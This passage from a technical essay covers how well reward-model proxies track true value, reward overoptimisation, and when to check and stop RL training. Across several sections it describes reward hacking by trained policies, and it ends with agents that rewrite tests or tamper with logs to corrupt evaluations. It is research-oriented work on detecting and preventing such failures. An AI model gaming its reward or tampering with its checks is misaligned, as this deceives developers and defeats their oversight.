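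This works only if the shared error tends to be larger for the better proxies. Provenzano checked this with 262 experiments from a consumer platform and 69 candidate proxies, using short-term profit as the outcome. He split each experiment's customers at random into two halves, then measured the experiment's effect on a proxy in one half and its effect on profit in the other. The errors in the two measurements were independent, so the agreement between the effects needed no correction. Across candidates, the rank correlation between this agreement and the shared error was 0.65.

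In simulations based on the same data, Provenzano counted how often each method ranked a random pair of proxies correctly. The best method, which corrected for the proxy's own noise but left the shared error in, was right 85% of the time. The uncorrected correlation was right 82% of the time, a method that removed part of the shared error 79%, and two methods that removed all of it 73% and 64%. When he set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected correlation fell to 60%, behind all but one of the corrections.

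The real data support the simulations, but not strongly. He ranked proxies on some experiments and tested the rankings on others. The methods came out in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but no single difference between them was statistically significant. The 262 experiments also provide less information than their number suggests, because a few dominate and leave the equivalent of about ten for a typical proxy. Only about a tenth of the variation in the measured profit effects was real. Most of the candidate proxies were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and for those 14 alone the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

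Provenzano agrees that the correction gives a better estimate of each proxy's alignment. A developer who wants a cosine should therefore remove the shared error, while one who wants only a ranking from a few hundred experiments may do better to leave it in. The ranking also needs the correction, however, when the tested changes tend to move the proxy and the true value in opposite directions. For example, people who click more also tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. The shared error then makes clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. Reward hacking follows the same pattern, since answers that score higher are usually better until training starts to raise the score without improving the answers. A developer who suspects that a reward is distorted should therefore not count on the shared error to help.

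### Training runs as experiments

A language-model developer has few A/B tests with long-term outcomes, but does have many versions of a model. These include checkpoints and runs that used different training data, penalty weights or learning rates. Each version can take the place of an experiment, with the starting model as its control group. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the starting model and from each version, using the same kinds of prompt for all of them.
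2. Score some of the answers with the reward model, and others, to different prompts, with a gold evaluation such as expert judgment.
3. Subtract the starting model's average scores to get each version's change on the proxy and on the gold evaluation.
4. Correlate the two changes across versions, and correct the result for noise in the averages.

Using different prompts for the two scores serves the same purpose as Provenzano's split of customers. If a version produces a lucky batch of answers, the luck affects only one score. The developer can easily generate new answers, so it does not need to estimate the shared error and subtract it.

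For example, a record might cover 40 versions, each with 200 answers for each score. Across versions, the changes have a variance of 0.050 on the proxy and 0.040 on the gold evaluation, with a covariance of 0.018, so the raw correlation is 0.40. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 1.4 on the gold evaluation, the averages over 200 answers have error variances of about 0.005 and 0.010. Subtracting these from the observed variances gives a corrected correlation of 0.018/√(0.045 × 0.030), or 0.49. With only 40 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

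Checkpoints from one run should not count as separate experiments, because each starts from the one before. Correlating the levels of the proxy and true value across checkpoints is especially misleading. If the proxy rises by one point at each of twenty checkpoints, while true value rises by one point at each of the first fifteen and falls by one point at each of the last five, their levels still have a correlation of 0.87. Runs that differ in their data or settings are better evidence, even if there are fewer of them.

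Unlike the correlation across answers that Ye and Benton recommend, this method includes the side effects that raising one answer's probability has on similar answers, because training produced those effects in the versions being compared. But the correlation requires only about a thousand gold scores and no training run, while comparing 40 versions with 200 gold scores each requires 8,000 scores and the training of every version. The correlation is therefore better for screening many candidate rewards before testing the few that remain by comparing trained versions.

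### Benchmark scores as predictors

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a stored set of answer pairs with the better answer marked. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better answer. Past changes can also show whether this score predicts how good the trained policy will be, with each reward model treated as one experiment. The developer trains a policy on each reward model, measures the policy's gain on a gold evaluation, and correlates the gains with the benchmark scores.

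The available evidence suggests that accuracy is useful but incomplete. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that accuracy predicts the gain better when combined with the variance of the reward model's scores. Like the win rates in tests of edited answers, accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so a reward model that makes small mistakes on close pairs can be as accurate as one that gives flattering answers a large bonus. Lamparth and colleagues' proof about stored answers applies here too, so a benchmark score is at best a prediction about policies whose answers resemble the stored ones.

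The correlation between benchmark score and gold gain also depends on which reward models the study included. Suppose it is 0.8 across reward models that range from poor to excellent. A developer choosing among the best of them faces a narrower range of scores. If that range is a third as wide and everything else stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.41. The benchmark would still identify bad reward models, but it would be much less useful for choosing between good ones.

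Such studies also tend to be small, since every data point requires a training run. With a dozen reward models, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.04 and 0.87. A benchmark score of 80% on 1,000 pairs also has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

### When the policy is trained on the proxy

All these correlations are limited because they describe changes made before anyone optimised the proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in past and future tests come from the same distribution. They call this a strong assumption that will not suit every application, and warn that their method may work poorly where conditions are changing quickly. They found no significant evidence against the assumption in their own data, where each test evaluated a candidate change to the product.

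Selecting among the kinds of change already in the records does not break this assumption. If proxy effects and true effects have a correlation of 0.8, and a company launches a change that is two standard deviations above average on the proxy, it can expect a true effect 1.6 standard deviations above average. But training on a reward model also produces kinds of change that the records do not contain, because it keeps moving the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

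The formula with C shows how much difference this makes. In the earlier example, the proxy adds padding to real work, here accuracy, while true value subtracts padding from it. If s is the standard deviation of changes in padding divided by that of changes in accuracy, and the two kinds of change are uncorrelated, the correlation between changes in the proxy and changes in true value is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

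| Padding changes, relative to accuracy changes | Correlation between effects on P and V |
|---|---|
| 0.3 times as large | 0.83 |
| Equally large | 0 |
| Twice as large | −0.60 |

The proxy looks excellent in a record of ordinary model updates, where padding rarely changes much. Once the policy trains on the proxy, padding is probably the easier quality to change, so the bottom row is closer to what the developer will see. The gradients of P and V are the same in all three rows. More versions of the same kind would only make the 0.83 more precise.

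The records therefore need to include some policies trained on the proxy. In a test adapted from Courty and Marschke, a developer can train one group of runs with a small weight on the reward and another with a large weight, then compare the correlation between proxy and gold changes in each group. A lower correlation in the large-weight group is a sign of distortion. Sloof and van Praag needed matched controls because companies chose whether to adopt EVA, but a developer can assign the weights at random, which rules out regression to the mean as an explanation.

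The comparison needs many runs. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 could easily be due to chance with twenty runs in each group, but would be statistically significant with fifty. Short runs of a smaller model would take less compute, but a smaller model may group answers differently and so find different ways to raise the score.

The developer should also compare the average change in true value between the groups. A correlation is not affected by a change that is the same in every run, so if all the heavily trained runs lost the same amount of true value, the correlation would not show it.

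## Checking whether alignment lasts as training continues

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current policy. Training makes large changes, so a cosine measured beforehand can be out of date long before the run ends, and it needs to be measured repeatedly. In Baker's linear model, f and g are fixed, so one measurement is enough for the life of the contract.

### The three answers after more training

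In the earlier example, a model gives a short correct answer (V = 2, P = 1), a long partly correct one (V = 0.5, P = 2), or a short wrong one (V = 0, P = 0), each with probability one third. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each probability by exp(P/β) and rescales, so a lower β means harder training on the proxy.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of correct, long, wrong | Average P | Average V | Cosine of logit gradients | Correlation of V and P |
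|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.87 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.82 | −0.71 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.67 | −0.96 | −0.69 |
| No penalty | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | none | none |

The scores and the 76-degree angle between the two reward functions are the same in every row, but the average score that each answer is compared with changes. The correct answer scores 1, which was the average before training. Once the average proxy score rises above 1, training makes the correct answer less likely. True value rises at first because wrong answers become rarer. When few of them remain, the long answer can become more common only by replacing the correct one.

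The last two columns differ because they describe different kinds of training. As β falls, true value changes in proportion to the covariance of V and P among the policy's current answers, so it peaks at about 0.87, when the covariance reaches zero at a β of about 2.3. The logit cosine describes plain gradient steps on the logits and turns negative earlier, at a β of about 4.6. The correlation is therefore the more relevant measure for a developer who uses a KL penalty.

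### Reward models under heavy optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They did this either by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores or by best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

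The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-n formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Baker's surplus also follows a parabola as the incentive strengthens, but that curve bends because of the worker's effort cost, and true value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

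They attribute α and β to two kinds of error. Errors unrelated to true value mostly reduce α, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy. In the earlier example with a thousand answers, such errors limited the gain in true value but did not make true value fall. True value falls only if errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true at the lengths in its training data.

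Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. In Baker's terms, the penalty is a weak incentive, which limits how far the policy moves but does not correct its direction.

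Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

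where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves further than about log(pM) has used up what the comparisons can tell it. The logarithm makes extra labels of the same kind a slow remedy. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful distance by only about 2.3, and if it was 8 before, the bound on the gain rises by about 13%.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they reached with best-of-n grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while the square root of M explained 80.3%. But log M alone explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

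Both halves of the test reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy and didn't train one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget fitted by selecting answers can't simply be applied to a training run. The relationship is still useful because it suggests that a developer who wants to train much further needs different data, such as comparisons of the current policy's answers.

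### Sudden drops

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, which would let a developer see the peak approaching. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases that are harder to anticipate. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings (road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and trained policies of increasing size on each. In five of the nine, larger policies ended with less true reward than smaller ones, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

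In one traffic setting, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Small policies learned to merge a car onto the motorway by slightly slowing the others. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised average speed because the more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never merged.

Pan and colleagues also correlated proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs of the same policy, once in the first 1% of training and again when the proxy was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases, including cases with reward hacking, but negative in the traffic example. It was lower but still high after training. Pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking, so the correlation gives some information about whether hacking occurs.

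One reason the correlations are misleading may be that runs of a single policy differ partly in conditions that raise or lower both rewards together, such as how many cars happen to arrive. Comparing several actions from the same starting conditions would avoid this.

They also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is chance. A policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better, so the difference alone does not show that it is bad.

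### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain why a proxy can help at first and then do harm, and the three answers illustrate their argument. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the three answers, and the possible policies form a triangle. From the centre, the steepest route for P raises the probability of the long answer and lowers that of the wrong one at the same rate. True value rises from 0.83 to 1.0 along this route, until the wrong answer's probability reaches zero. That probability cannot go any lower, so the path turns and follows the edge of the triangle, where the long answer replaces the correct one and true value falls to 0.5.

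The stopping rule needs only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true value. If the next stretch of the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, true value must rise along that stretch when φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, and might fall otherwise. The rule stops training at the first turn that makes a fall possible, which happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate.

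In the example, φ is 0 before the turn and 60 degrees after it. With θ at 76 degrees, the rule stops at the edge, which is the best point on the path. A developer who wrongly believed θ was at most 25 degrees would continue, because 60 + 25 is below 90, and would end at 0.5. If the proxy were perfect, a developer who set θ at 76 degrees would stop at an average score of 1.67 when 2 was available.

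Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks, using randomly drawn pairs of rewards and proxies at various distances from each other. Without the rule, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule therefore suits systems in which a drop would be much worse than a missed gain. The 19.3% figure depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail.

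The rule is impractical for a language model because there are too many situations and actions to list. Its geometry still suggests when to measure again. The direction of training changes when some behaviour reaches its limit, for example when almost no wrong answers are left or every answer already uses the format the reward favours. An estimate made before that point is little help in predicting what the policy will do next.

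### Proxies that hold only near the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as the policy before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely meets, so the correlation can fail as training changes the policy.

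They prove a lower limit on the gain in true value for any new policy:

gain in V / σᵥ ≥ (1/r) × [gain in P / σₚ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

σᵥ and σₚ are the standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from it. For a single prompt, χ² is the sum over answers of (new probability)²/(base probability), minus 1.

With the three answers, r is 0.24. At β = 2, the proxy's gain is 0.39 standard deviations and χ² is 0.157, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.027 on the gain in true value. The actual gain is 0.034. At β = 1, the lower bound is negative, and true value has fallen below its starting level. A developer can compute this bound during training without any new gold scores, but it is sensitive to r. At β = 2, it is positive only if r is above 0.14.

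Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on χ² in five settings with a known true reward. In four of them the policy takes many steps, so they penalised changes in which situations it reaches and which actions it takes there, whereas the usual KL penalty covers only its choice of action in each situation. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
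|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

The KL penalty worked well for the chatbot, whose whole answer counts as one action. It failed in the glucose setting because slightly smaller doses of insulin, each close to the base policy's choice, gradually brought the patient to glucose levels that the base policy rarely allowed. Agents that use tools over many steps are vulnerable to the same problem. The results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the most true reward. A developer who cannot measure true reward would have to guess that strength.

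The KL penalty is also weak when a few answers have enormous errors in their scores. Suppose one answer in a million gets 1,000 undeserved points. A policy that gives that answer 1% probability raises its average score by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, some policies with a small KL divergence can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

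A χ² penalty is much harder to evade in this way, because the same policy has a χ² of about 100. If the rest of the score is true value with a standard deviation of 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a gain of about zero, which is correct.

Kwa and colleagues searched reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, though they warn that future rewards may differ. But light tails are not enough for safety. In the three-answer example, no error exceeds 1.5, yet true value still falls because the error is tied to length and the policy can easily write longer answers.

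### Forecasting the peak from the starting policy

A developer can predict part of this decline before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true value from training on P with penalty weight β is exactly

covariance of V and exp(P/β) / average of exp(P/β)

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers to one prompt. For the three answers this gives 0.034 at β = 2 and −0.011 at β = 1, as in the table. The developer scores one set of answers with both the proxy and a gold reward, tries a range of β, and chooses a value before the predicted peak. In their tests, estimates of reward gains usually settled with under a thousand samples per prompt, but needed more when β was small.

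The forecast becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the stored answers, because fewer of those answers resemble what it now writes. By a standard approximation, the effective number of answers is n/(1 + χ²), where n is the number stored. With 1,000 stored answers, the effective number is 650 for the three-answer policy at β = 1 and about 20 for a policy as selective as best-of-100. The forecast also cannot predict the effect of answers missing from the sample, such as the one-in-a-million answer above.

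Actual training may also follow a different path. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved much less reward at a given KL divergence than the formula allows, while best-of-n came close to that limit. Forecasts can therefore rule out a bad reward or a very low β, but the developer still needs measurements from the run.

### What to measure, and when

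The most informative measurement is the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward across the current policy's answers to the same prompt, because it shows whether more training will help. The average gold score shows whether training has helped so far, but it changes little near its peak. If the maximum gain is 0.5 standard deviations and the gold score is a parabola in the policy's distance from its starting point, the score has fallen by 0.1 standard deviations only when the policy is about 45% past the best distance.

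One sample can supply both the change in the average gold score and the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the current policy writes four answers to each of the same 200 prompts at each check, which requires 800 gold scores. If half the variance in gold scores comes from the prompts, the standard error of the change in the average gold score between two checks is about 0.035 standard deviations, so a fall of 0.1 will usually be detectable. The within-prompt correlation has a standard error of about 0.04. The prompts need to be kept out of training, because training on them could raise the policy's scores there without improving its answers to other prompts.

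The spacing of checks should depend on how far the policy has moved, not on elapsed time. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so checking at equal step intervals is reasonable. If the gold score follows their parabola, overshooting the best distance by 10% loses 1% of the gain, and overshooting by 25% loses about 6%. If the curve is smooth, four checks before the forecast peak and a few after it would be enough, which takes about 5,000 gold scores.

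Abrupt changes are the weak point of any such schedule. A developer can guard against them by saving the policy at every check and by tracking signals that cost almost nothing between checks:

- a sharp rise in the proxy score, or in how often a phrase or format appears
- a change in answer length, or in how often the policy uses a tool
- a behaviour that has reached its limit, so that training must change direction
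- a value of χ² at which the stored gold scores no longer represent the policy.

Each of these is a reason to check early, but not enough reason to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) compares automatic stopping rules on healthy and hacking runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs and halted 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same point in both. Stopping every run at a fixed point halted 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation score halted 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking.

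Internal signals are less well tested. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed, and the model's internal activity looked different for eight of these answers than for eight normal ones. Because this difference was seen after the collapse, it does not show that the signal would have appeared in time.

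The checks lead to three decisions:

1. If the gold score has fallen by more than about two standard errors since its best check, return to the policy saved there.
2. If the correlation is no longer clearly above zero, stop training on this reward model. With 800 gold scores that means a correlation below about 0.08. In the three-answer example, stopping there captures about 90% of the available gain.
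3. If the correlation is still clearly positive but the gold score is flat, test whether the policy has stopped moving before blaming the reward. A weak reward or a small learning rate looks the same.

A developer who stops on the second sign can have people compare answers from the current policy, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and continue training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not recover the loss that α captures, which comes from errors unrelated to quality and is present from the start.

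Retraining also carries a risk, because a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking. Developers should therefore keep the gold scores they use for checking separate from the retraining data and, if possible, get those scores from a different source.

### What a known reward leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a true reward and could measure it exactly, which let them see where it peaked. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. This second gap is the hardest part of the problem. A rater may choose an answer that only appears better, and a gold reward built from such choices would keep rising while the system got worse. The system would still pass every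 check above.

The gold reward may itself be open to exploitation. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their "true" reward for comparison, although they did so in the other settings, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. This reward was a larger reward model, better than the proxy but still a proxy. Checking a policy against such a reward every so often is safer than training on it, but repeatedly choosing runs by the same gold score would gradually exploit it.

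Researchers can also disagree about which reward is the true one. In Pan and colleagues' glucose setting, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who cannot easily pay. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, using health as the true reward and a proxy that put weight on the cost of insulin. Both teams found reward hacking, but a policy that one team would call hacked might satisfy the other.

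Such a disagreement changes when training should stop. Suppose a second designer values the long, partly correct answer at 1.5 instead of 0.5. By her values, the policy improves from 1.17 before training to a peak of about 1.53 at a β of about 0.5. At the same β, the first designer's true value is 0.67, below where it started. Measuring the proxy cannot settle which of them is right. If the correlation has reached zero under one set of values and is clearly positive under the other, whether to continue training depends on whose values count.

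Sometimes nobody can score true value until long after training, as with a tutoring system's effect on pupils' later results. The developer must then rely on a limit on χ² and a cautious estimate of r from any early judgments, since these protections need no new gold scores. They keep the policy close to behaviour that people have already seen, so it misses any improvement that lies further away.

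The policies in these experiments were mostly too weak to act against their evaluators. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might break down once a policy could deliberately manipulate the reward. Wang and colleagues describe agents that rewrite tests or tamper with logs, which can corrupt the gold score at the same time as the proxy. Developers whose agents can access their own evaluation during training should score the checks on a system the agents cannot reach.
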